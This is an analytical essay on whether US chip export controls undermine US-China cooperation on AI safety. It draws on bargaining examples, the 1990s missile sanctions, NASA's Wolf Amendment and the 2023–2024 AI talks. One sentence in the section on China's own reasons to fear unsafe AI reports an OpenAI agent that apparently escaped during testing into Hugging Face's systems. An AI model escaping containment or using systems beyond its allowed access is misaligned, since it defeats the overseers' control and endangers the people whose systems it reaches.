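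Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, asks in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (2026) how to prevent security narratives from becoming "tools of exclusion". A month later, she warned in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) that safety cooperation becomes politically difficult if governments treat every advance in AI as a gain for one side and a loss for the other. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), published in September, recommends avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. This suggests that distrust rises and falls with events, and that Washington could reduce it without lifting existing controls. Fu and Xiao are both critics of US policy, so they have a motive to stress the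 damage it does.

Reactions to a May 2026 paper by the US company Anthropic fit their account. The paper called for tighter controls on compute and argued that a US lead of 12 to 24 months would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" because it advised Washington to slow China down instead of advocating dialogue. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports Triolo's objection that Anthropic had publicly attributed Chinese progress to "illicit extraction, loopholes, and authoritarian ambition", which would make technical talks harder.

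Other Chinese commentators see a commercial motive. Analysts at Fudan University wrote that Anthropic's proposals for guarding against AI risks could not be entirely separated from its wish to consolidate its market advantage. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* reports that when American companies accused Chinese ones of distillation, Chinese media repeatedly used the phrase "the thief crying thief", because Anthropic had trained its own models on data taken from the internet.

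Distrust could also affect what the two governments can discuss. Most Chinese companies publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safety features. MacCarthy and Schonander therefore think open models are a proper subject for joint technical work. But if American negotiators pressed China to restrict them, Beijing would see a disguised attempt to make Chinese AI less competitive. MacCarthy and Schonander do not think export controls rule out safety talks, but they want the two kept separate and warn against using the talks for the same purpose as the controls.

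One study gives some evidence that Chinese readers do not discount a safety argument because of who made it, which they would do if distrust were general. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) examined 61 mainland Chinese media sources on four Western essays about advanced AI. In 85% of the sources the writers took no position on the essay, and the coverage was mostly serious and sympathetic. One essay was by Amodei, a prominent supporter of chip controls, and a popular account on the messaging app WeChat described him as "gentle and elegant".

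However, Chinese editors had often removed the parts most likely to offend. Only 43% of the sources mentioned US–China competition, and for Amodei's essay the figure was 18%. A leading financial news provider translated nearly all of the essay but left out the paragraph that named the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. The study therefore shows that Chinese readers take Western safety arguments seriously when the hostility has been removed, but a negotiator in Beijing would know about it.

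Silicon Ranch concedes much of what Qian says about Chinese colleagues but maintains that the controls are a safety measure because they reduce the number of actors with powerful AI. The paper argues that American researchers overlook the question of who keeps the technology. They reason that everyone wants to avoid catastrophe, that the spread of AI makes catastrophe more likely, and that everyone should therefore support controls. A Chinese researcher can accept the first two claims and still not want the United States to be the country that keeps the chips.

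Silicon Ranch proposes that the US government and RAND work on controls while groups such as the AI model evaluator METR and the safety organisation Concordia AI build ties with Chinese counterparts. It considers controls with engagement better than controls alone, and controls alone better than engagement alone. It compares this approach to nuclear policy, where a country can try to stop others from getting the bomb and still work with them on reactor safety and waste.

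The division is realistic for expert contacts. Xiao, who has taken part in Track 2 dialogues, says they continued quietly as tensions grew. But only governments can accept limits on a country's AI or admit inspectors, and the US government both imposes the controls and proposes the agreement. Bessent, for example, announced the AI talks in May 2026, and after Moonshot released Kimi K3, he floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies.

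The nuclear comparison also leaves out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty combined denial with an offer, promising countries that gave up the bomb access to peaceful nuclear technology. Silicon Ranch suggests a similar offer for AI, in which Washington would stop all chip sales to China but give Chinese companies broad access to American cloud computing, with checks for dangerous uses. It concedes that Beijing or Chinese companies would probably find this condescending.

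### Racing

Triolo also fears that denial encourages a race. He writes that many policymakers in Washington believe the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans in every area, will gain a decisive advantage. Officials in Beijing know that they believe this. If either government thinks the other is pulling ahead, neither will want to discuss slowing down, and each may direct its chips to one or two favoured companies.

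A week after the first broad export rule, Geoffrey Miller, who had taught students at a Chinese university, commented under poppinfresh's *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China* (2022) that the rule would signal to China that it was in an arms race. He added that many of his students had already seen learning about AI as something of a patriotic duty, so by his account the competitive spirit predated the rule.

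Denial does not seem to have made China race at any cost, even on the evidence of two critics of the controls. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that after Washington approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying it, even though it was better than the domestic chips they could get. China has also kept its checks on new models. Developers must pass a security assessment and file their models with the Cyberspace Administration of China before public release, and they had filed more than 700 by the end of 2025.

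The filing rules are weak evidence that Beijing is cautious about the most serious risks. The tests cover 31 listed risks, according to Lawfare, but they test content safety, and a model could pass them and still help someone attack a power grid. The H200 decision is better evidence because it deprived Chinese laboratories of computing power. It suggests that Beijing is not sprinting to AGI, though Beijing could still be in a longer race, giving up some capability now to avoid depending on American chips later.

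Anthropic argues that denial reduces racing. According to Domino Theory's summary, it expects that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will release new models sooner, and both governments may hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A wide American lead might well make American companies less hasty, but it is harder to see why it would slow Chinese companies, which would have further to go. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, is not convinced that a large American lead produces safer outcomes. He thinks Anthropic should admit that tighter chip controls will undermine the cooperation it says it wants.

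### Exit

Beijing's reluctance over the H200 fits exit better than any of the other effects. Xiao wrote in April 2026 that outside controls were closing China's traditional routes to advanced technology but speeding up its efforts to innovate at home. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that denial forced China to build cheaper, open and self-sufficient AI, which it then gave away. On OpenRouter, a service that connects software developers to many models, Chinese open models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. This share measures how little Chinese companies now depend on American approval, but it doesn't establish that denial caused the rise, because low prices would have attracted many of these users anyway.

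Exit matters for cooperation because it removes American leverage. Another commenter in the 2022 discussion predicted that once China relied less on American chips, Washington could no longer use them to obtain safety standards. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) offers some evidence of this, attributing the absence of chip controls from the Beijing summit partly to China's reduced urgency about getting relief. But the officials whom Beall met in Beijing shortly before the summit still complained about the controls, so China had not lost interest in relief.

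Self-sufficiency could also make an agreement harder to check. Ding points to on-chip verification, which would use features of the chips to show whether a country was keeping its promises. If Chinese data centres ran on Nvidia chips, inspectors might rely on features that Nvidia had built in. With Huawei chips, they would need Huawei's help, and Washington would have to trust the result.

The usual reply is that China was pursuing a chip industry long before October 2022. Beijing set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014, and Chinese investors were soon bidding for foreign companies. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists several failed bids. A 2015 offer for Fairchild Semiconductor failed partly because of US security review, the Obama administration blocked a Chinese fund from buying the American assets of the German company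 Aixtron, and the Trump administration stopped the sale of another American chipmaker in 2017.

China's policy of building its own chips was at least eight years old by 2022, so that year's controls clearly did not start it. But the failed bids show that American denial also began before 2022, and each refusal gave Beijing another reason to build at home. The controls may also have changed how Beijing pursued the policy. Chinese companies freely bought Nvidia's best chips until 2022, but by 2026 the government was discouraging them from buying a good one. This is consistent with the claim that denial sped up China's move away from American chips, though Huawei's chips had also improved in the meantime.

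A country that makes its own chips can still take part in talks. The US and Chinese presidents agreed to an official dialogue on AI at the summit where chip controls hardly featured. China can also negotiate with Washington while belonging to the AI cooperation organisation it has launched in Shanghai.

### The cost of signing with a rival

All four effects concern China's interests or its judgement of American motives. Resentment is a further obstacle, and it could prevent a deal that would otherwise suit both countries. In the bargaining example, racing was worth 8 to China after denial, and the United States would give China at most 28. Suppose resentment at being denied chips makes signing a deal with the United States 25 worse for China. China would then need at least 8 + 25 = 33, which is more than the United States would give.

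A smaller cost would narrow the range of shares that both countries would accept, but not eliminate it. If the cost were 10, they would accept any share for China between 18 and 28. If it were more than 20, the width of the original range, no share would be acceptable to both. Only a cost that comes from signing counts, because anger that China would feel whether or not it signed doesn't make racing more attractive relative to an agreement.

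Chinese leaders might refuse an AI safety agreement because signing while the US controls remained could make them look weak at home. They might also fear that a concession would convince Washington that pressure works and invite more of it. If the agreement included inspections, an inspector counting chips in a Chinese data centre might find smuggled ones, and Washington could use the discovery to tighten the controls.

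Nobody knows how large a disadvantage Beijing sees in cooperating while the controls are in force. Beijing has reason to exaggerate it, since a country that seems harder to satisfy may get better terms. The disadvantage must also vary with the level of cooperation. Beijing agreed to talk in May 2026 with the controls in force, so the disadvantage of talking was evidently small enough to accept, but that doesn't show how large the disadvantage of accepting limits would be. Cooperating could even be an advantage if Chinese leaders valued being treated as one of two equal AI powers.

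The form of an agreement may also affect how hard it is for China to accept. MacCarthy and Schonander favour "parallel" action, in which each government takes its own safety steps and tells the other about them, without requiring a concession in return. China would not have to sign anything or be seen to yield. But either government could quietly stop, so the method is better suited to exchanging information than to limiting frontier models.

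Another way to reduce resentment is to lift part of the denial. Sebastian Mallaby, who calls the export controls "an act of aggression", thinks Washington should consider loosening them in exchange for a safety pact, which would make the denial conditional. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the United States should refuse any exchange of "chips for safety", as it did in 2024. In the example, chips would reduce China's cost of signing and add to its share. They would also improve its chances in a later race if the agreement failed, so the offer is hard for Washington to make.

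### Surveys and experiments

Research on Chinese public opinion makes a backlash plausible. China Focus' *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* reports a survey of 2,506 people between October 2025 and January 2026. It found that the public would support retaliation if Washington raised tariffs or imposed new export sanctions, even at a cost to China's economy. Limits on rare-earth exports were the most popular method. This willingness to accept a loss rather than give in is what the cost of signing represents. But the question was hypothetical and concerned trade, and respondents also expected the United States to treat China as an equal, which a balanced agreement on AI might do.

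Experiments give better evidence of cause, because researchers can remind some respondents of American pressure and compare their answers with those of respondents who got no reminder. Steinberg and Tan (2023), in *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, ran three survey experiments in China between 2019 and 2021. They found that US protectionism reduced support for trade in general, even with countries that had done nothing to China, an effect they call generalised reciprocity. If this effect extends from trade to AI, American denial might make the Chinese public less supportive of international projects, even those without the United States.

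Pressure can also turn people against the policy that the foreign government wants. Gueorguiev, McDowell and Steinberg (2020), in *The Impact of Economic Coercion on Public Opinion*, reached this conclusion by studying American threats over China's currency policy. The explanations they considered include changes in people's material interests and the activation of national identity. In AI talks, a more respectful approach might help if the cause were wounded national identity, but Washington would have to offer better terms if people thought the policy was against their interests.

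*US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* describes an online experiment in which researchers reminded some Chinese internet users of competition with the United States in AI, or of US sanctions on Chinese technology companies. These users became more willing to share personal data with private companies, and the researchers thought nationalism was the likely reason. People who feel their country is under pressure may therefore accept personal risk to help its companies compete, and they might tolerate less cautious AI development for the same reason.

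None of these studies measured whether people would support an AI safety agreement with the United States. They also measured public opinion, whereas a small group of leaders would decide whether to sign. Public anger could make signing more politically damaging, but the Chinese government has considerable power over what the public hears about an agreement. The experiments support the direction of the effect, but they can't be used to estimate whether it would exceed 20 in the example.

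### China's own reasons to fear unsafe AI

Denial does not remove the dangers that AI poses to China, and many Chinese experts describe those dangers much as American experts do. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) compiles public statements by leading technical and policy figures in both countries. Experts on both sides were worried about AGI, systems that escape human control, and an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The paper covers prominent people who chose to speak, so it shows that the concern exists but not how common it is.

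Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* considers it unlikely that Chinese experts were saying such things to reassure foreigners, because they were speaking largely to Chinese audiences. It adds that some may have wanted to appear farsighted. Xue Lan, a leading scholar of AI governance at Tsinghua, has addressed both foreign and Chinese audiences. His institute, I-AIIG (2026), reports that he joined Chinese and American scientists in Washington in April 2026 to warn of existential risks from AI. According to Pekingnology, he discussed AI risks and China's responsibilities in July with *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

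Concordia AI found that monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a column in Jewish World Review. The columnist concludes that China already takes the risks seriously, and that the difficulty is persuading its officials that "AI safety" is not another name for holding the country back.

However, a government that fears its own models can regulate them at home without an agreement with Washington. It needs cooperation mainly for dangers that cross borders. Xiao cites an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and engineers used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai to help contain it. She proposes that the two governments begin with emergency contact points. China could want a warning about an American accident no matter how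 much it resented the chip controls.

Fear of disaster could outweigh resentment and make an agreement on limits possible, but US fear has more effect than China's. Suppose the loss from signing is still 25 and both countries put the chance of disaster at 0.4 instead of 0.2. China then needs 31 and the United States will give up to 46, so a deal is possible again. If only China believes the higher figure, it needs 31 but the United States will give only 28, so there is no deal. If only the United States believes it, China needs 33 and can get up to 46, so a deal is possible. US fear has more effect because, after denial, the United States expects to win the race and so has more to lose from a disaster.

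## Earlier cases of denial in missiles and space

The United States has denied China technology before, and the outcome is known in two cases. In the 1990s it used conditional denial, imposing sanctions on Chinese companies that sold missiles and offering to lift the sanctions if China stopped the sales. In 2011 Congress made a nearly unconditional denial when it barred NASA from most work with China without naming anything China could do to end the ban.

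### Missile sanctions and Chinese promises

The missile dispute concerned the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal arrangement that the United States and six allies set up in 1987. Members restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, along with the parts and tools listed in an annex. China did not help draft these rules, and its officials thought they were unfair because they covered missiles, which China exported successfully, but not the strike aircraft that the United States sold.

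Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, attributes China's missile exports mainly to a shortage of money. In the 1980s Beijing cut its military orders and told arms factories to fund themselves. In 1984 one of them began developing the M-9, a missile with a 600-kilometre range, solely for export.

Washington and Beijing made three bargains over such sales, and China later published export rules. The table draws on Medeiros and on Kan's 2015 report for the US Congress, *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*.

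| Date | What the United States gave | What China gave | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1991 to March 1992 | An end to sanctions on two companies | A written promise to follow the MTCR's guidelines | 34 M-11 missiles went to Pakistan in November 1992 |
| October 1994 | An end to the sanctions of August 1993 | A ban on exporting complete missiles above the MTCR limit | Sales of parts and factory equipment to Pakistan and Iran |
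| November 2000 | A waiver of sanctions and a fresh look at satellite licences | A promise not to help any country develop nuclear-capable missiles, and to publish export rules | Reported shipments of parts to Pakistan, and new US sanctions in September 2001 |
| August 2002 | No relief from the 2001 sanctions | The promised export rules | Further sales of parts; the MTCR did not admit China when it applied in 2004 |

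The first sanctions punished two companies for helping Pakistan with the M-11, a shorter-range missile. President George H. W. Bush also blocked sales of fast computers to China and new licences to send American satellites there for launch. Before the sanctions took effect in June 1991, an American envoy offered to drop them if China accepted the MTCR, but China refused. It agreed in November, when James Baker made the first public visit to Beijing by a senior US official since the Tiananmen killings of 1989. Medeiros gives the sanctions much of the credit, but he also thinks Deng Xiaoping needed to show Communist Party conservatives that repairing relations with the West would bring benefits. China cancelled a sale of M-9s to Syria even though it had taken a down payment.

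China's promise was vague. Baker announced that China intended to observe the guidelines, while the Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it "may consider" doing so. China later confirmed Baker's version in a secret letter, but the two sides never settled whether the promise covered the M-11 missile. China advertised the M-11 as carrying 800 kilograms for 290 kilometres, just short of the 300-kilometre limit, but it could exceed that range with a 500-kilogram warhead.

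In September 1992 Bush agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters, which Beijing considered a breach of a 1982 agreement on arms sales to the island. China withdrew from talks on arms sales to the Middle East, and in November it shipped the M-11s to Pakistan. Medeiros thinks the shipment was probably retaliation, but Kan thinks China had probably planned it already and would have gone ahead anyway. If Medeiros is right, China's restraint on missiles depended on what Washington did about Taiwan.

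The Clinton administration imposed new sanctions in August 1993, and within about a month it offered to waive them if China made a firmer promise. China would not negotiate until Clinton had approved the sale of a supercomputer and exempted commercial satellites from the sanctions. Even then the talks made little progress until June 1994, when he stopped linking China's trade status to human rights. The joint statement that October closed the M-11 loophole by applying the limit to a missile's inherent capability, regardless of the range and payload the seller advertised.

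China kept to the literal terms of this agreement. Medeiros reports no further exports of complete missiles above the limit, but Chinese companies helped Pakistan build a missile factory and sold Iran machine tools and guidance parts. In 1995 Chinese officials told Washington that their promise had never covered the MTCR's annex, which lists such items.

The bargain of November 2000 was meant to cover this kind of help, but according to Kan, a Chinese company reportedly sent Pakistan 12 shipments of missile parts in early 2001. The sanctions that followed in September stopped all satellite exports to China. Beijing published its export rules in August 2002, two months before a summit with President George W. Bush, but Bush kept the sanctions because he doubted China would enforce the rules. In 2011, US intelligence was still reporting Chinese supplies to Pakistan's missile programmes.

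Beijing also had grounds for complaint. As of 2015, no president had issued a waiver for a satellite export to China since 1998, so the launch business Washington had offered in 2000 did not return. China had published its rules late and enforced them poorly, but it did not get the relief it might have expected in return for publishing them.

### How much the pressure achieved

Medeiros concludes that American pressure and inducements changed Chinese policy. He developed the thesis into a book, *Reluctant Restraint*, in which US diplomacy had "a significant and enduring role" in China's gradual turn against the spread of weapons, according to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary. Medeiros separates changes that probably would not have happened without Washington from changes already under way that Washington sped up or widened. The missile promises are in the first group, since few people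 in China wanted them, and they were also the promises China kept least well.

The United States had more success with China's nuclear exports. China had helped Pakistan's bomb programme in the early 1980s, but it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and published nuclear export rules in 1997. That October it promised to start no new nuclear projects with Iran, which the treaty did not require. In return, President Clinton activated a civilian nuclear trade agreement that had been dormant since 1985, and an American company later won a contract to supply reactors to China. This was also conditional denial, because Washington had withheld reactor technology until China changed its export policy.

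Medeiros attributes the difference mainly to Chinese officials' growing belief that the spread of nuclear weapons was bad for China. Few of them believed this about missiles, which they saw as ordinary weapons. They treated their missile promises as favours to Washington that they could withdraw when relations soured. Even on nuclear weapons, American officials continued to suspect Chinese companies of dealings with Pakistan's weapons programme, and by 2001 the CIA had stopped reporting that China appeared to be keeping its promise on Iran.

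This finding gives some support to both sides of the argument about AI. Under pressure, China made promises it would not otherwise have made, as McGuire would expect. But it kept them better where Chinese officials shared the American view of the danger, and many Chinese experts already share the American view of the dangers of AI. Medeiros also found that US policies that seemed to threaten China's basic security pushed it away from arms control. In July 2000 a senior Chinese arms control official warned that Beijing would withhold cooperation if the United States deployed a national missile defence. If Beijing sees the chip controls as a similar threat, the missile record is a reason to expect less cooperation.

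Some American officials and experts thought the sanctions too broad and counterproductive, and said China would have cooperated more if it had helped to write the rules. Others thought them too weak, because they usually applied to companies rather than the government. Kan found that about half of the Chinese organisations sanctioned under George W. Bush had been sanctioned more than once. Robert Einhorn, who had negotiated with China for the Clinton administration, objected in 2003 that sanctions were "simply imposed" and no longer used to bargain for better behaviour.

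Until 2000, Washington usually offered to lift missile sanctions in return for a specific promise, and it obtained three. After 2001 it imposed sanctions far more often, many for fixed two-year terms, and obtained fewer new commitments. Still, China published its missile export rules in 2002, and by 2006 sanctioned companies were seeking American training in export controls. Kan takes these requests as evidence that the sanctions worked by hurting the companies' business. One of the companies, the arms maker NORINCO, signed a statement on compliance in 2008 but tried to sell weapons to Libya in 2011 despite a United Nations embargo.

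China would probably have sold fewer complete missiles in the 1990s even without sanctions. The Iran–Iraq war had ended, Russia was selling large quantities of cheap weapons, and Beijing had capped the profit on arms exports at 5%. Launching a foreign satellite brought in $15 million to $30 million with much less trouble. These changes make it hard to credit sanctions with the whole decline, although Washington could also withhold access to American satellites.

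Contact between experts also helped. Chinese weapons scientists learned about arms control on visits to American institutions in the 1980s, and some returned home and founded China's first research programmes in the field. American foundations paid for part of this work. Medeiros thinks these specialists later made Chinese officials more willing and more able to honour their commitments. These contacts continued through years of sanctions, which supports Silicon Ranch's view that a country can combine controls with engagement.

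### The ban on NASA's work with China

The Wolf Amendment became law in April 2011 as a condition on government funding. According to Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*, it bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China or any Chinese-owned company. Secure World Foundation's *10 Years of the Wolf Amendment* says it was meant to put "speedbumps" in the way of new agreements. Verdict adds that its supporters wanted to keep China out of the International Space Station.

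China now has its own space station, Tiangong, and critics blame the amendment. Responsible Statecraft's *Can the US start cooperating with China — in space?* (2021) attributes China's decision to build alone "almost entirely to the United States". *Space Race 2031* (Chang, 2024) calls Tiangong "a natural product" of the amendment.

The dates do not support such a strong claim. China's leaders approved a crewed space programme in 1992, with a space station as its last stage. They approved the station in September 2010, seven months before the amendment. China launched a small test station in September 2011, which it must have built before the amendment passed.

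But American exclusion began before 2011. In 2007 China expressed interest in joining the International Space Station, and the United States was unwilling to admit it. If it had been admitted, China might have built its own station later or made it smaller. According to a CSIS commentary, exclusion led China to accelerate its space programme, but the Chinese station's timetable is poor evidence for this, because in 2010 China aimed to finish by about 2020 and it finished in 2022. China would probably have built a station anyway, and exclusion mainly removed the chance that it would also join the international one.

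The International Lunar Research Station is a more plausible effect of the ban. China and Russia agreed to build it in March 2021, with a basic version due by about 2035, and have since recruited other countries. NASA's lunar programme, Artemis, relies heavily on bilateral agreements, which the amendment prevents NASA from making with China. An article in The Space Review, an online magazine, argues that the restrictions push Beijing towards other partners and reduce Washington's influence. But Russia had its own quarrel with the West and had complained that American lunar plans left it a minor role. China had also been sending probes to the Moon since 2007, so it would probably have wanted a lunar base whatever Congress did.

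Some cooperation survived the amendment, which does not cover multilateral meetings or contacts with individual scientists. NASA and China signed an agreement in 1997 on geodesy, the measurement of the Earth's shape and gravity, and renewed it in 2010. Kulacki (2013) reports in *Wolf Usurps NASA Authority on International Cooperation* that NASA suspended this work after the amendment and was resuming it in late 2013. In 2021 the two space agencies exchanged orbital data to keep their Mars spacecraft from colliding. China also lent Moon samples to two American universities in 2025.

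The exchange over Mars resembles the warnings an AI agreement might include. Each side had a spacecraft to protect, and neither had to reveal much about its technology. It is a small example, but it shows that two governments can exchange safety information while one refuses almost all other cooperation.

The law also discouraged contacts that it did not forbid. Physics Today's *Ban on US–China space-program ties means missed opportunities for NASA* (2013) reports that organisers barred Chinese scientists from a NASA conference on planets around other stars, then reversed the decision and called it a misunderstanding. The Space Review says the law has discouraged nearly all potential cooperation between NASA and China. Neither country can easily rescue the other's astronauts because, as The Space Review also notes, American Dragon and Chinese Shenzhou capsules use different docking mechanisms.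 It says a technical solution would require the governments to coordinate and would raise fears of technology transfer.

RAND found a similar problem in nuclear safety. In the 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) says that a lack of earlier contact between experts later impeded similar help to China, even though circumstances tended to favour it. A ban on contact can therefore make safety cooperation harder years later, when both governments may want it.

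### Which case the chip controls resemble

The missile sanctions punished particular sales, and Beijing usually knew what promise would end them. The Wolf Amendment sets no such terms. Congress can authorise exceptions, and later versions let NASA certify that a project poses no risk of passing on sensitive technology, but nothing China does would automatically end the ban. The same article in The Space Review suggests that China might accept limits on espionage in exchange for space cooperation, which would turn the ban into conditional denial, but nobody has tested this.

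The chip controls are closer to the space ban. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes them as "explicitly designed to safeguard an American advantage in AI". China could not satisfy that aim by behaving better, because the aim is for China to stay behind. Washington has loosened the controls several times, but in exchange for other things, such as the tariff on the H200. In November 2025 it suspended the wider Entity List restrictions as part of a trade truce in which China suspended limits on rare-earth exports. Beijing could reasonably conclude that it can win relief by supplying minerals but not by taking safety measures.

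The space comparison has an important flaw, because the Wolf Amendment stops American officials from cooperating. The lack of joint missions since 2011 is therefore no evidence that China became less willing. The chip controls do not prevent the two governments from discussing AI safety, so China's response to such talks is better evidence of what it wants. The controls also deprive China of a product that its companies need. By contrast, NASA was not supplying China with rockets or station modules, so China lost a partner but the ban did little to slow its main programme.

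The missile comparison is an even weaker guide to whether China would accept limits on its own AI. China's promises to Washington restricted what it sold to other countries, but not its own arsenal. China had designed the M-9 for export, but its army adopted the missile and fired several near Taiwan in 1996. A similar promise on AI might stop Chinese companies from selling a dangerous model abroad, but a pause in frontier training would restrict China's own programme.

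China also depended on the United States far more in 1991, when it was poor, isolated after Tiananmen and short of customers for its rockets. By 2002, Medeiros was already warning that sanctions no longer hurt China much. Transfers of AI models would also be harder to detect than missile shipments, because copying a model leaves no cargo to photograph. Even though the 34 M-11s were physical objects at a Pakistani air base, the State Department and the CIA disagreed for years about whether complete missiles had arrived, and Washington did not make a formal finding until 2000.

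Finally, the reward in the missile bargains was easier to withdraw than chips are. Washington licensed satellite launches one at a time and could refuse the next licence if China broke its word. Chips that have reached a Chinese data centre stay there. The cloud access that Silicon Ranch proposes would be closer to a satellite licence, because Washington could cut it off.

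## AI talks under tightening chip controls, 2023–2024

China kept meeting the United States about AI while Washington tightened its chip controls, even though the controls specified no commitment China could make to have them lifted. Between November 2023 and November 2024, the two governments reached three agreements on AI and held one day of official talks.

| Meeting | Nearest US chip control | What China agreed to | Level of cooperation | Cost to Beijing |
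|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | Rule of 17 October 2023 | A declaration on the risks of frontier AI | Shared principles | Almost nothing |
| Woodside, 15 November 2023 | The same rule | Official talks on AI | Talking | Almost nothing |
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | The same rule, with wider controls under discussion | To keep carrying out what the presidents had agreed | Talking | A day of officials' time |
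| Lima, 16 November 2024 | New controls on 2 December 2024 | A statement that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons | In form a limit, in substance a principle | Some distance from Russia |

### Bletchley and Woodside

Britain brought governments and AI companies together at Bletchley Park fifteen days after the US Commerce Department stopped Nvidia from selling China its slowed-down A800 and H800 chips. China signed the summit's declaration alongside the United States, the European Union and 25 other countries, according to The Diplomat. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. They promised to work together to understand the danger, but the declaration did not require them to pass laws or delay any models.

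Britain had announced the summit in June, so Chinese officials had probably settled most of their position before the October rule came out. Their signature therefore shows that a new control did not make Beijing pull out, but not whether it made Beijing more or less willing to cooperate. The first broad controls, in force for a year by then, had not kept China away either. Staying away would also have had disadvantages for a government that wanted a say in the rules and had just published a Global AI Governance Initiative.

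Two weeks later President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. They also made deals that day on the fentanyl trade and contacts between the two armed forces. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* describes progress on both over the following months, including a call between the top generals in December. The AI talks were thus part of a wider effort to repair relations, which had broken down over Taiwan and a Chinese spy balloon. Beijing may have agreed to the talks mainly to improve relations.

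Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, believed that AI required some cooperation. But he told the Los Angeles Times, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that their urgency was "considerably lower than ours" and that they expected a long process. The newspaper describes the aim as an emergency channel for AI, like the Cold War hotlines. At Woodside the two countries agreed only to talk, whereas a working channel would have taken them to the third level, exchanging warnings.

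### The Geneva talks of 14 May 2024

The governments took six months to arrange the meeting. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that Washington was meanwhile considering extending its controls from chips to the software of advanced AI models. On the day of the talks, Biden announced steep tariffs on Chinese goods, including a quadrupled duty on electric cars.

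American officials had limited the agenda in advance. A senior official told reporters that the talks were not meant to promote "any form of technical collaboration" and that US technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation" (Reuters preview in DT Next, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*). These limits seemed to leave little room even for the exchange of AI testing standards and procedures that the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) had recommended less than three weeks earlier as a politically achievable way to build trust.

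Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which included officials from the Commerce Department, the agency that writes the chip controls. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. According to the Chinese summary, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, he brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office and the Cyberspace Administration, the regulator that checks new models before release.

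Each government published a short account of the talks. In the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), Watson called the discussion "candid and constructive". She wrote that the two sides had explained how they manage AI risk and that the United States had raised concerns about AI misuse, including by China, but she did not mention chips.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry called the exchange in-depth, professional and constructive. It wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, and it offered to work with other countries, including the United States, on a global framework. It also protested against American "restrictions and repression" in AI (English wording from the State Council's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI*, 2024). Its account left out the American complaint about misuse and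 recorded only two points of agreement: that AI brings both opportunities and risks, and that both governments would keep carrying out what their presidents had agreed in California.

American participants later said the meeting went worse than either statement suggests. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials treated the danger of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Chris McGuire, who cites the Geneva talks as evidence for maximum pressure, gives much the same account. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment assigns less blame. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), he writes that the Americans came for a detailed discussion of extreme risks, that the Chinese wanted the controls lifted, and that the two sides had expected different conversations.

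Ryan Hass, a former White House official on China who now directs the Brookings Institution's China centre, blames both governments. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared". He thinks diplomats should have agreed on the agenda beforehand.

The fullest Chinese account is an essay that Geopolitechs published soon after the Geneva meeting, written by a former practitioner of international law who had taken part in US-China expert discussions. The essay calls the meeting a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" and says nobody should have expected more. It counts the meeting as a success because officials discussed AI calmly despite tense relations.

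The author also noted that Beijing chose the Foreign Ministry department that handles relations with the United States to lead the Chinese team, although the ministry's arms control department normally negotiates on global AI governance. This choice suggested that China saw the talks mainly as part of its relationship with the United States, as it had seen climate talks, and that AI safety was secondary.

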